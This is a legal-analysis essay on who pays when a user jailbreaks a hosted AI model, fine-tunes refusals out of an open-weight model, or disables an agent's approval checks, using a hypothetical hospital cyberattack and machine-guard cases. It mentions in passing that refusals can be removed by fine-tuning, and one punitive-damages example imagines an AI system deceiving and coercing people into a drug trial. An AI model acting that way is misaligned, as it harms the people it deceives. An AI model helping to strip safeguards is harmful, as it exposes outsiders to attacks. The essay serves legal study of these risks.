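As of early December 2026, no reported court decision has divided damages between a user who removed an AI system's safeguards and the developer. The rulings so far settle preliminary matters, such as where a case should proceed or whether it can continue.

The most important early ruling came in a case where the victim was the user. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. AI companies still claim that protection, including in the Florida State litigation, where a widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech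 Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have also rejected defences based on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Character.AI has since settled, so there will be no verdict in that dispute on who was at fault.

Lawyers who expect courts to divide responsibility disagree mainly about what a plaintiff must prove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see the technology as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host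 or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

Plaintiffs often don't sue the user, which makes it harder for courts to divide liability between user and developer. The user may be dead or have no money, and suing him would give the developer someone else to blame. Madison Askins, a bystander injured in the Florida State shooting, sued only OpenAI companies and Altman in *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The widow's suit also names the accused gunman, so it could eventually require a court to compare a user's responsibility with a developer's.

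## Does the user's wrongdoing end the developer's liability?

Plaintiffs may choose not to sue the user, but he is the easiest defendant to hold liable. In the hospital case he attacked on purpose. Even if he had only wanted to copy some files, he would be liable in negligence, because a reasonable person would have realised that breaking into a hospital's network could endanger patients. Someone who removes safeguards without meaning any harm can also be liable. An administrator who turns on automatic approval for an agent's actions to save time may owe damages if the agent then wrecks an outsider's system and a careful administrator would have kept approving its actions manually. His employer would normally have to pay as well, since he was doing his job.

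*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. Such an offence might deter some users, but it would not increase the patient's compensation.

The user's wrongdoing does not release the developer from liability. Several parties can be legally responsible for one injury, and the patient can win against the developer if she proves duty, breach, factual cause and proximate cause.

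### Whether the developer owed the patient any care

People generally have no legal duty to stop a stranger's crime, but they do have a duty not to create unreasonable risks, which can include giving someone else the means to do harm. Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with another person's wrongdoing or makes that wrongdoing possible. The Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of American tort law, and courts often follow it although it does not bind them. The patient can therefore argue that a developer that released a powerful model was more than a bystander.

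Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) think the section goes too far. They call it "neither banal nor innocent" and object to how it works together with the Restatement's rules on proximate cause and dividing damages.

A judge can still end the case before a jury hears it by ruling that the defendant had no duty. The Restatement recommends that judges consider this when the defendant was carrying on an ordinary, accepted business. Some car buyers will foreseeably drive badly, and some gun buyers will misuse their guns, but the Restatement says it would be "troublesome" to let juries decide in every such case whether the seller had screened its customers well enough. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether a customer has a driving licence. Courts in some states have also refused to hold gun makers liable for foreseeable shootings, independently of the federal statute that now protects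 those makers from many lawsuits.

A court can rule that a defendant had no duty even when the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which a worker caught COVID-19 on the job and infected his wife. The California Supreme Court held that employers had no duty to prevent such infections because of the consequences that duty would have for the wider community.

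An AI developer would compare itself to a car dealer, because most of its customers, like the dealer's, do nothing wrong. The comparison works better for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a dealer loses control of the car at the sale, whereas the developer of a hosted model runs it for the user throughout the attack. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that many courts will hear suits over misuse, partly because AI companies acknowledge the danger, but that courts in some states will refuse.

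Some people in the industry would go further and protect developers completely. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that only specific applications of a technology should create liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers total immunity indefensible, both as a reading of the law and as policy. He accepts that courts may need to narrow the developer's duty in many settings, but he does not try to say exactly where.

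### What reasonable care would have required

Judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose extra monitoring would lower the yearly chance of an attack like the one on the hospital from 3% to 1%. If an attack would cause $10 million in losses, the monitoring would prevent an expected $200,000 in losses a year, so the developer should be willing to spend up to that much on it. Counting losses to other possible victims would raise that limit. The burden of monitoring includes both its price and any legitimate work it blocks.

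Nobody can put exact numbers on most of this, so courts rely heavily on what other companies do. Failing to follow industry practice is strong evidence of negligence. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that following it is not a complete defence, because a whole industry may have neglected a cheap precaution that clearly works.

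It is less clear whether a court would ask if the developer should have released the model at all. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to avoid that question. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether he should have bought a lighter car. Weil thinks they will likewise check whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not examine its larger choices.

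Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that social norms accept the ordinary risks of driving but not the release of a dangerous AI system on the excuse that nobody knows how to make it safe. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes a British judge's remark that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot play there without substantial risk.

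These precedents help the patient less than they may appear to. An AI model has many harmless uses, so she could hardly show that it was too dangerous for anyone. The cricket club won its case because the chance of a ball hitting someone was so small. She would do better to argue that the developer should have released the model more safely, for example to a limited group first.

### Whether more care would have prevented the injury

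The hospital case assumes that the user could not have carried out the attack without the model. To prove factual cause, the patient must also connect her injury to the developer's carelessness. If the carelessness was leaving out a filter, she must show that the filter would probably have stopped the user.

The developer could reply that the attacker would have got past the safeguard, since he could afford many attempts. But a longer series of attempts gives the provider more time to notice, and many attackers would presumably give up. The patient needs evidence about this particular attacker, such as how long he tried and what he did when the model refused.

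In a real lawsuit, the developer would also argue that the user could have used another model. This defence grows stronger as capable open-weight models spread.

Ramakrishnan points out that developers can benefit from choosing a riskier kind of release, because victims must prove causation and, without a provider's logs, may never be able to show which model the attacker used. He argues that a negligence rule partly offsets this, since a developer that chooses the riskier release without a good reason is more likely to be found in breach of its duty of care. A rule that ignored care would not give developers this reason to avoid riskier releases.

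### A crime can be the risk that made the developer careless

The user's crime matters most at the last step, proximate cause. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, such a crime released the defendant from liability if it was a superseding cause. According to Open Casebook, an online library of law teaching materials, a crime was not superseding if it was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's negligence, or if the likelihood of such a crime was what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The Third Restatement drops the term but leads to much the same results. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies this limit when someone else's independent act also caused the harm.

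A user's crime can also be the danger that the developer should have guarded against. Suppose a developer was careless to release a model that could attack computer networks but lacked adequate safeguards against that use. Those safeguards were needed because somebody might attack a network. When somebody does, the developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the attack was an unrelated event.

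The result would be different if the developer had been careless about something else. Suppose it had tested its cyber safeguards thoroughly but neglected the system's tendency to give bad medical advice. The attack on the hospital would then be unrelated to the risk the developer neglected, and the patient would lose on proximate cause.

The rule has also been applied outside AI, in a Colorado case where a man named Garcia sued a cab company after he was hurt coming to the rescue of one of its drivers. According to the Colorado Supreme Court (2024), a lower court reasoned that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of proximate causation if the crime was foreseeable and the injury was among the risks to be expected from the defendant's conduct.

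Much depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. The developer would describe it narrowly, as the chance that one user would find one unusual prompt and then cripple one hospital, while the patient would describe it as the chance that someone would get past the safeguards and attack an essential service. The broad description is hard to reject because developers test for cyber misuse before release and publish the results. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is flexible, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

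Proximate cause excludes liability for some remote harms. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) writes that Meta could plausibly be liable for releasing an open-weight model if terrorists modified the model and used it to build a bioweapon. Meta could not be liable if Chinese companies learned from the model and OpenAI then caused a disaster by rushing out an unsafe system to stay ahead of them.

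### Should a careful developer pay too?

Under negligence, the patient gets nothing from a developer that took reasonable care, even if the user has no money. Under strict liability, the patient would not have to show that the developer was careless. Weil supports strict liability partly because customers who are harmed can switch to a competitor, but outsiders like the patient have no such influence. If developers do not pay for harm to outsiders, he argues, they will spend too little on preventing it. Strict liability would also encourage them to invent new safeguards, whereas negligence mainly encourages them to adopt existing ones.

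American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which remain hazardous however careful everyone is. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* would extend strict liability to advanced AI. The same idea underlies the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The model legislation covers only catastrophes, so it probably wouldn't apply to an injury to a single patient.

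Courts would find it a large step to hold AI developers strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have applied this rule to people who use dangerous things but have generally refused to apply it to sellers. The Third Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and developing powerful models is becoming more common. Weil himself expects judges to find it strange to treat software development like blasting.

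#### Lost public benefits

Ramakrishnan objects to a general rule of strict liability mainly because useful capabilities would be lost. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that speeds up email so much that a criminal can spread more malicious software. He thinks hardly anyone would want the developer to pay in these cases, but the rule would require it.

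He makes the same point about modification. In his example, a university takes a copy of a developer's model and trains it carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university may be liable. If the developer also had to pay, even though it had no reason to doubt the university's competence, it would be less willing to share its models.

Weil replies that if AI benefits the public in ways that developers cannot charge for, governments should subsidise those benefits directly, because excusing developers from paying for the harm they cause is a poorly aimed subsidy. Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would work, because even a heavily subsidised developer would want its model to refuse any request for computer code that might lead to a lawsuit, including when the user was almost certainly honest. The government would have to reward particular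 answers in particular circumstances, which would be very hard to administer.

On deliberate misuse, however, Weil has moved considerably closer to Ramakrishnan. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said developers should be strictly liable for misuse only if the risks to outsiders exceed the public benefits that developers do not capture. Otherwise he would apply negligence. A Rhode Island bill he helped design would make a developer strictly liable for an AI system's wrongful conduct only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The hospital's attacker intended it, so the bill would not help the patient.

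The two scholars therefore agree that a developer should pay if it skipped a reasonable safeguard and the misuse followed. They still disagree about a careful developer whose model does more harm than good. In that case, Ramakrishnan would ask whether the release itself was careless. In practice, a jury would have to weigh the same risks and benefits under either approach.

#### Insurance and bankruptcy

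A developer can insure against a risk only if an insurer can estimate it. Ramakrishnan thinks developers would struggle to buy insurance against all misuse of general-purpose models because the models have so many possible uses. He compares developers to makers of non-defective component parts. Courts have declined to hold those makers strictly liable when another company builds the part into a defective product, partly because they could not insure against everything that others might do.

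Weil would make liability insurance compulsory and base the required amount on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A developer that could not persuade an insurer or its investors to cover the risk could not deploy the model. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he acknowledged that policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion. That is a thousand times the patient's damages, so the limit matters mainly for catastrophes.

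Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can produce less care when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets is choosing a safety programme to guard against a $200 billion catastrophe. It can lose at most $5 billion, so a 1% risk of the catastrophe costs it $50 million on average but costs society $2 billion.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Developer's expected total under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme |
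|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves money by choosing the basic programme, but under negligence it does better with the advanced one, because a careful developer owes nothing. Even negligence would not lead this developer to choose the comprehensive programme, which is best for society because it prevents far more loss than it costs. If courts required that programme, the developer would find it cheaper to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

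#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay in advance for catastrophes that no developer could pay for afterward, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a risky drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each person.

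The method could also apply to misuse. If a jury decided that the release behind the hospital attack had carried a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it would add $100 million to the patient's $10 million. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests legislation that would send part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

Existing law is an obstacle to Weil's plan. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts have been reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil says regulators must make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence, because a jury at least knows how the system failed. His plan also depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes, and nobody knows whether they will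 be.

### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The aim is to change behaviour, so the rule should be used to compare parties that respond to the threat of damages. A user who expects never to pay has little reason to change his behaviour, even though the rule, taken literally, points to him because he could have prevented the attack at no cost.

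The provider of a hosted model is often the party best able to prevent misuse, because it controls the accounts and most of the safeguards. Weil thinks the case for holding a provider liable is much stronger if it could have detected the misuse and shut it down. He adds that companies in a chain of hosted services have contracts with one another, so they can shift the cost to whichever of them can best control the risk.

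The developer of an open-weight model usually has no such contract with the people who alter it. Weil would have courts ask whether the developer or the modifier added most of the danger. If a dozen other models could do everything the original could, and the modifier trained it specially for hacking, most of the danger came from the modifier. The developer would be the main source if the original model had exceptional abilities and its refusals could be removed in an afternoon.

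Under current law, being the cheapest avoider influences whether judges find a duty and what juries decide reasonable care required, but it does not itself make anyone liable. It also does not always identify a single party. The employer, the provider and the developer may each have had a cheap precaution available, and each may be negligent for not taking it.

### The hospital case, version by version

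In the jailbreak version, the patient's claim depends mainly on what the developer knew. She would probably fail to prove breach if the developer had layered safeguards comparable to its competitors', fixed weaknesses promptly and had no sign of trouble from this account. The jailbreak's success would be weak evidence of breach, because testers have broken even the best-defended models.

The plaintiff's case is much stronger if the user exploited a weakness that a researcher had reported weeks earlier and the developer had not fixed, or if the developer's monitoring had flagged him for attempting attacks and nobody suspended his account. A jury would easily understand the failure to suspend him, and suspending one account takes almost no effort. The developer would reply that he could have opened another account, so she would need evidence that a suspension would have stopped him or delayed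 him long enough for the hospital to defend itself.

Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness, without further proof, when a model clearly malfunctions, which might help her. One of his suggested definitions of a malfunction is behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions, and a model trained to refuse cyberattacks that then takes part in one seems to fit. The developer would answer that the model did not malfunction by itself, since a determined criminal worked to produce the behaviour. No court has settled that argument.

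In the fine-tuning version, the patient can easily show that the harm was foreseeable. The patient will have more difficulty naming something the developer should have done differently, since the developer could do nothing once the user had his own copy.

She would need evidence from before the release. The best would be an internal test showing that the model, once tampered with, could cripple a hospital network. Records showing that the developer ignored objections from its own safety staff would also help, as would evidence that a competitor had safely released a similar model in stages. If the tests had found no dangerous ability, or if equally capable models were already available, the developer would probably win.

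If a stranger had removed the refusals and shared the modified model, the patient could sue him as well, if she could find him. Section 19 applies to modifiers as much as to developers, and someone who published a model specifically because it no longer refused to help with attacks would have trouble arguing that this attack was unforeseeable.

If an employee switched off the safeguards, the injured woman's strongest claim, after the one against him, is against his employer, which could easily have split the administrator rights between employees. A jury would be even less sympathetic to the employer if he had disabled the checks before, or if the supervisor had noticed that the log had stopped recording and done nothing. The employer would argue that it had no reason to suspect a trusted employee, and that guarding against him would have slowed everyone else's work.

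The developer has a good defence in this version, because the commands looked like routine maintenance and the missing checks belonged to a customer. That defence would weaken if the developer's monitoring had identified the target as a hospital outside the customer's business and the developer had let the agent continue. It would also weaken if other customers had reported the same kind of abuse and the developer had kept selling access without warning anyone or adding a check of its own.

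## Is a manufacturer liable after someone takes the safety guard off its machine?

American courts have spent decades on a similar dispute about machinery. A manufacturer sells a machine with a safety guard, the buyer removes or bypasses the guard, and the machine injures someone, usually a worker. The worker generally cannot sue the employer, because workers' compensation, which is no-fault insurance for job injuries, replaces that lawsuit. So he sues the manufacturer and argues that the machine was defective. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design, or a missing or inadequate warning. The guard cases mostly concern design and warnings, and courts disagree about them.

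### The hole in the safety gate

The rule most favourable to manufacturers comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked for about three weeks at a factory that made plastic beads. His moulding machine had a sliding gate over its moving parts and would not run while the gate was open. The gate prevented the factory from moulding its beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so the factory cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. Robinson's hand went through the hole, and the mould closed on it.

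Reed-Prentice, the manufacturer, knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen them in two identical machines at the factory, and it had written to the customer to complain about them while refusing to change its design. The jury made Reed-Prentice 40% responsible, but the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, threw out the verdict. The court held that a manufacturer must sell a machine that is safe at the time of sale, but is not responsible if somebody later destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". It thought a wider duty would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products. It accepted that workers' compensation may leave an injured worker unable to sue the employer who created the danger, but did not see this as a reason to make the manufacturer pay.

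Judge Fuchsberg dissented and would have held Reed-Prentice liable for failing to warn the workers and for negligent entrustment, which means handing a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. Reed-Prentice had already sold the factory three such machines, and the factory had altered all three in the same way and repeatedly asked for a safer version. An expert said that controls that kept both of the operator's hands busy would have added $200 to the cost of a $28,000 machine, and that a different gate would have added $400 to $500. Negligent entrustment would fit a claim against an AI provider that kept serving an account it had flagged for attempted attacks. It fits a claim against the publisher of an open-weight model much less well, because the publisher usually doesn't know who downloads it.

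### Guards that come off easily

Pablo Lopez was driving a forklift without its overhead guard when an accident left him quadriplegic. His employer had taken the guards off two of its eight forklifts so that workers could drive them into trucks, according to the lower court's opinions in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*. The New York Court of Appeals let his claim go to trial in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986). It distinguished cutting a hole in a gate from detaching a guard that the manufacturer had made detachable, and cited evidence that the forklift "was purposefully manufactured to permit its use without the safety guard".

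Later New York courts have read this exception narrowly. In *Barnes v. Pine Tree Machinery* (1999), the guard was hinged for cleaning and not permanently fixed. The manufacturer still won because nobody had shown that the machine worked better without the guard or that the manufacturer had designed it to run that way.

A plaintiff can also argue that the guard was badly designed, as in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (New York Court of Appeals, 2014). A farmer's post-hole digger had a plastic shield over part of its rotating shaft. The shield sometimes hit the ground during drilling, and after about four years it was so broken that he took it off. He then lent the machine to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter was helping with a fence when the shaft caught her jacket and tore off her right arm.

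The defendants relied on *Robinson* because nobody disputed that an intact shield would have protected her. The court answered that *Robinson* applies only to products that were safe when sold, and that a jury could find this one was not. An engineer for the manufacturer had admitted that the shield sometimes hit the ground and that nobody had tested whether it would withstand this. The jury had awarded $8.8 million and assigned 35% of the responsibility to the distributor, 30% to the manufacturer, 30% to the farmer, 3% to the stepfather and 2% to the dealer.

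Judge Smith, dissenting, pointed out that a new shield cost $40 and took half an hour to install. He thought the jury had looked for whoever could pay, and asked whether anyone would hesitate to blame the farmer if he had been as rich as the companies. A developer sued alongside a man with $0.5 million would have reason to worry that a jury would do the same.

### New Jersey's rule for foreseeable changes

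The Supreme Court of New Jersey took the opposite view of foreseeability in two cases decided on the same day. One of them, *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984), involved a machine that shaped molten metal, which its manufacturer had sold without a guard. Manuel Soler's employer used a trip wire to convert the machine from manual to automatic operation and added a gate. Soler was clearing a jammed part when the machine restarted and closed on his hand.

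The court sent his case back for trial. It held that a manufacturer remains liable if a defect in the original design helped to cause the accident, even if someone has substantially changed the machine since. A manufacturer is also responsible for injuries from a later change if it could have foreseen the change and prevented it or reduced its effect.

The companion case is closer to AI safeguards because the plaintiff complained that a safety device was too easy to remove. In *Brown v. United States Stove Co* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1984), an employer had removed the devices that shut off the gas to a heater when the pressure got too high. It then ran the heater for up to 15 years, and by the time of the accident the gas pressure was about 100 times what the heater was built for. A flare-up set Fred Brown's clothes on fire. His expert testified that an unusual screw thread, costing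 a few pennies more, would have made the devices much harder to remove.

The court rejected *Robinson* and thought a jury could find the removal foreseeable because the gas industry knew how badly people treated such heaters. But Brown lost because he had shown only that the other thread would have made removal more difficult, and the court concluded that it would not have stopped people so determined to run the heater beyond its limits. Justice Schreiber agreed with the result but would have decided the case on duty. He thought a safety device is not defective merely because someone can remove it, though it might be if a small child could.

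### Statutes and the Restatement

Some states have statutes on this. Kentucky's *Circumstances under which defendant is liable* makes a manufacturer liable only for harm that would have happened if the product had been in its original, unmodified condition. This applies whoever changed the product, unless that person was following the manufacturer's specifications or instructions. Under the Indiana Code's *Modification or alteration of product*, a change is a defence only if the seller could not reasonably have expected it.

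The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) takes a third approach. Comment p to section 2 treats misuse, modification and alteration as facts that can affect several issues in a case, and makes none of them an automatic defence.

| Effect of a later alteration | Where the rule applies | Result if a user retrains an open-weight model until it no longer refuses |
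|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | New York, for design claims; Kentucky | The developer usually wins. In New York, the injured person can still argue that the refusals were badly designed from the start. |
| Defence only if the seller could not reasonably have expected the change | Indiana; New Jersey | The defence fails, because developers know that people remove refusals. The injured person must still prove a defect and causation. |
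| One fact among others | Restatement (Third) | The jury considers the retraining when it decides whether the model was defective, what caused the injury and how to divide responsibility. |

Kentucky's exception for alterations that follow the manufacturer's instructions could matter when a user removes safeguards by accident. If a business followed the developer's fine-tuning guide and this caused the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the developer might not be able to use the alteration as a defense.

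### Is an AI model a product?

These rules were developed for physical goods, and it is unsettled whether they cover AI. Courts have traditionally distinguished products from ideas and from services, for which they ask only whether the provider worked carefully. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes a case in which readers of a guide to wild mushrooms became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, although other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products.

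Courts have recently disagreed on whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that the federal judge in Florida who let the Character.AI suit proceed also treated the chatbot as a product. A Missouri appeals court did the same with Lyft's ride-hailing app in 2025. In 2023, a federal court in California accepted that certain features of social media platforms could be products, while a California state court held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

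Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, would decide whether something is a product by asking why products liability exists, not whether the thing is tangible. She argues that products liability exists mainly to control the risks of mass production, and the same ChatGPT code reaches everyone who uses it. She thinks a model that a law firm has trained on its own documents looks more like a custom service. By that reasoning, an original model could be a product while a copy fine-tuned for one client was not.

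Ramakrishnan objects that products liability covers only the sale or commercial distribution of a product. A company that publishes a model's weights for free to promote something else it sells has arguably made a commercial distribution, but a company with no commercial motive almost certainly hasn't made one. He warns against stretching the law to cover free releases, because products liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who put a free model into a free app could then be strictly liable for its defects.

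Hosted models raise a different problem. Customers buy access to a model that runs on the provider's machines, and much of the safety work is monitoring how people use it. Ramakrishnan thinks a jury told to judge a product's design may overlook a provider's failure to monitor use or suspend an account. In a negligence claim, the jury can consider that failure directly.

Calling the model a product would help the patient in the hospital case less than the phrase "strict liability" suggests. Sharkey notes that most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. In a state like Kentucky, calling the model a product could even hurt the patient, since it would bring in the alteration defence. Suing for negligence instead might not avoid that defence, because *Robinson* applied its rule to both negligence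 and strict liability.

### Is a refusal a bolted guard or a removable one?

A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so in that respect they are more like the forklift's guard than the bead machine's gate. But *Lopez* depended on the manufacturer's purpose, and a developer that trains a model to refuse normally wants the refusals to stay. As in *Barnes*, a user's ability to remove them would not show that the developer meant people to use the model without them.

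The developer's own conduct could supply the missing evidence. Many developers of open-weight models also publish a base version without refusal training. The patient could compare that to selling the forklift with its guard already off. The developer would say that researchers need base models, and that a version with refusals is a separate product with a separate purpose. If the attacker had used the base version, he would not have removed anything, and the developer could not argue that he had altered the product.

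The patient's better argument, based on *Hoover*, is that refusals this easy to remove were never a reasonably designed safeguard. She could cite a 2012 decision, published by the New York Courts, that protected a manufacturer whose machine had "an appropriate and difficult-to-remove safety feature". The developer would reply that the farmer's shield broke during ordinary digging, whereas the hospital's attacker deliberately removed the refusals. The shield more closely resembles safeguards that weaken during harmless fine-tuning. A developer that knew this happened and never tested for it would be in much the same position as the digger's makers.

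The patient would also need to identify an alternative design that works. The expert in *Hoover* proposed a steel shield or a guard whose removal would stop the machine from running. The closest equivalent in AI is filtering the training data, but that is unproven for the hacking skills used against the hospital. Without it, the patient might have to argue for refusals that take longer to remove, and *Brown* shows how that argument can fail. If the attacker would have kept training the model for another day, the stronger refusals would not have protected her.

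*Robinson*'s rule on changes made after a product "leaves the possession and control of the manufacturer" doesn't fit the jailbreak of a hosted model, because the user doesn't alter the model and it never leaves the developer's control. The developer would have to argue instead that the jailbreak was misuse. *Hoover* treats misuse differently from the removal of a safety device, because a manufacturer remains responsible for misuse it could have foreseen. Developers expect jailbreaks, so they would do better to cite *Robinson*'s remark that foreseeability does not matter when someone abuses a product by "consciously bypassing built-in safety features".

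The case of the employee who switches off an agent's checks fits products liability least well. His employer used the agent but never sold it, so the claim against the employer is for ordinary negligence. The developer supplied a component, and Sharkey points out that suppliers can be liable for defective components, but no guard was missing from this one when the employer received it. The developer would be in a weaker position if it had sold the whole agent with an approval step that customers could turn off for speed. The patient could then argue, as Lopez did, that the developer had built the agent to run without its guard.

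### What a warning can achieve

A failure-to-warn claim can survive even when a design claim fails. Luis Liriano was 17, had recently come to the United States and had worked at a supermarket for a week when a meat grinder caught his hand. The grinder had come with a guard, which somebody removed while the store owned it, and it carried no warning. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals said that the alteration defence does not always defeat a failure-to-warn claim, because the reasons for not making manufacturers design against later changes apply less, or not at all, to warnings.

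The case then returned to the Second Circuit, the federal court that had asked for that ruling. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), the court upheld the verdict against Hobart, the manufacturer. The jury had assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store. A second jury, asked only about Liriano's own carelessness, put one third of the fault on him. If the first jury's split applied to the remaining two thirds, Hobart's share would be about 3.3% of the total.

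Hobart had argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. The court replied that a warning can also inform people of a safer way to do the job. Drivers who can see a steep hill gain little from a sign about it, but they may change their route if a sign points to a flatter road. Liriano might not have known that guards existed or that he could ask for one.

The user who attacked the hospital knew about the safeguards and removed them because they were in his way, so a warning would not have changed his mind. The patient had no dealings with the model and could not have read a warning. Even an ordinary worker can lose a warning claim under New York law. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024) describes a butcher's apprentice who lost an arm after co-workers removed a guard to speed up the work. His warning claim failed because he should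 have known from common sense that the unguarded grinder was dangerous.

Warnings could still reach people who mean no harm, such as a business that should retest a model after fine-tuning it. A site that hosts altered models can label the ones that no longer refuse harmful requests, so that nobody builds one into a customer service tool by mistake.

The patient might argue that the developer should have warned hospitals. Sharkey notes that manufacturers can have a duty to warn about dangers they discover after a sale. If the developer had learned after release that its model could break into a common type of hospital system, it could have told hospitals to fix the weakness. This hospital took reasonable care of its network, so it would probably have acted on the warning. This claim is much more promising than arguing that the model should have carried a warning label.

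Sharkey would go further and consider a duty to build new safeguards. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, a 2019 US Supreme Court decision about turbines to which other companies' asbestos parts were added. In her comparison, a company that learns people are fine-tuning its image generator on child sexual abuse material may have to warn or act. But *DeVries* was a maritime law decision about equipment that needed the dangerous part to work, whereas a model works without anyone removing its refusals.

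*Liriano* may help the patient more with causation than with warnings. The Second Circuit held that when conduct is careless because it tends to cause a certain injury, and that injury happens, the defendant must produce evidence that its carelessness made no difference. Ramakrishnan expects such rules to matter in cases about cyberattacks, where the evidence may not show clearly what the model contributed. A developer that had carelessly left out a filter against hacking would have to produce evidence that the attacker would have got past it. In *Brown*, the court instead inferred from years of deliberate abuse that a better design would have failed, and the developer would use the attacker's determination to argue for the same inference.

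### Injured workers and injured strangers

The employers who removed or cut through guards wanted to mould beads onto a cord or get a forklift into a truck, not to hurt anyone. The hospital's attacker is far more blameworthy, which makes it easier for a court to leave all the responsibility with him. But a machine guard exists mainly to prevent accidents, and the bead machine's gate served that purpose by protecting workers from their own lapses, even though the owner could cut through it. An AI system's refusals exist partly to stop people who intend harm. If they stop only people who give up at the first refusal, they fail at that purpose, and an attack by a determined user is strong evidence of the failure.

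The victims also differ. Robinson and Liriano worked next to the altered machine and were entitled to workers' compensation, and Liriano bore part of the blame for his own injury. The patient cannot see that somebody has altered a model, has no chance to refuse to work with it, and bears none of the fault. The young woman in *Hoover* comes closest to her, because she did not own the digger, work for its owner or have any part in removing the shield. But she was standing beside the machine, which her stepfather had chosen to use.

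A hole in one machine's safety gate endangers the workers at that machine, but someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can give the altered copy to any number of people, each of whom can use it against strangers. Schreiber worried in *Brown* that everyone who bought a heater would have to pay for a part that was harder to remove, when only one injury had come to light among 50,000 heaters sold over 20 years. A developer can similarly object that precautions burden its honest users, but it cannot assume that one altered copy will lead to only one injury.

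## What does firearms law say about products that are easily converted?

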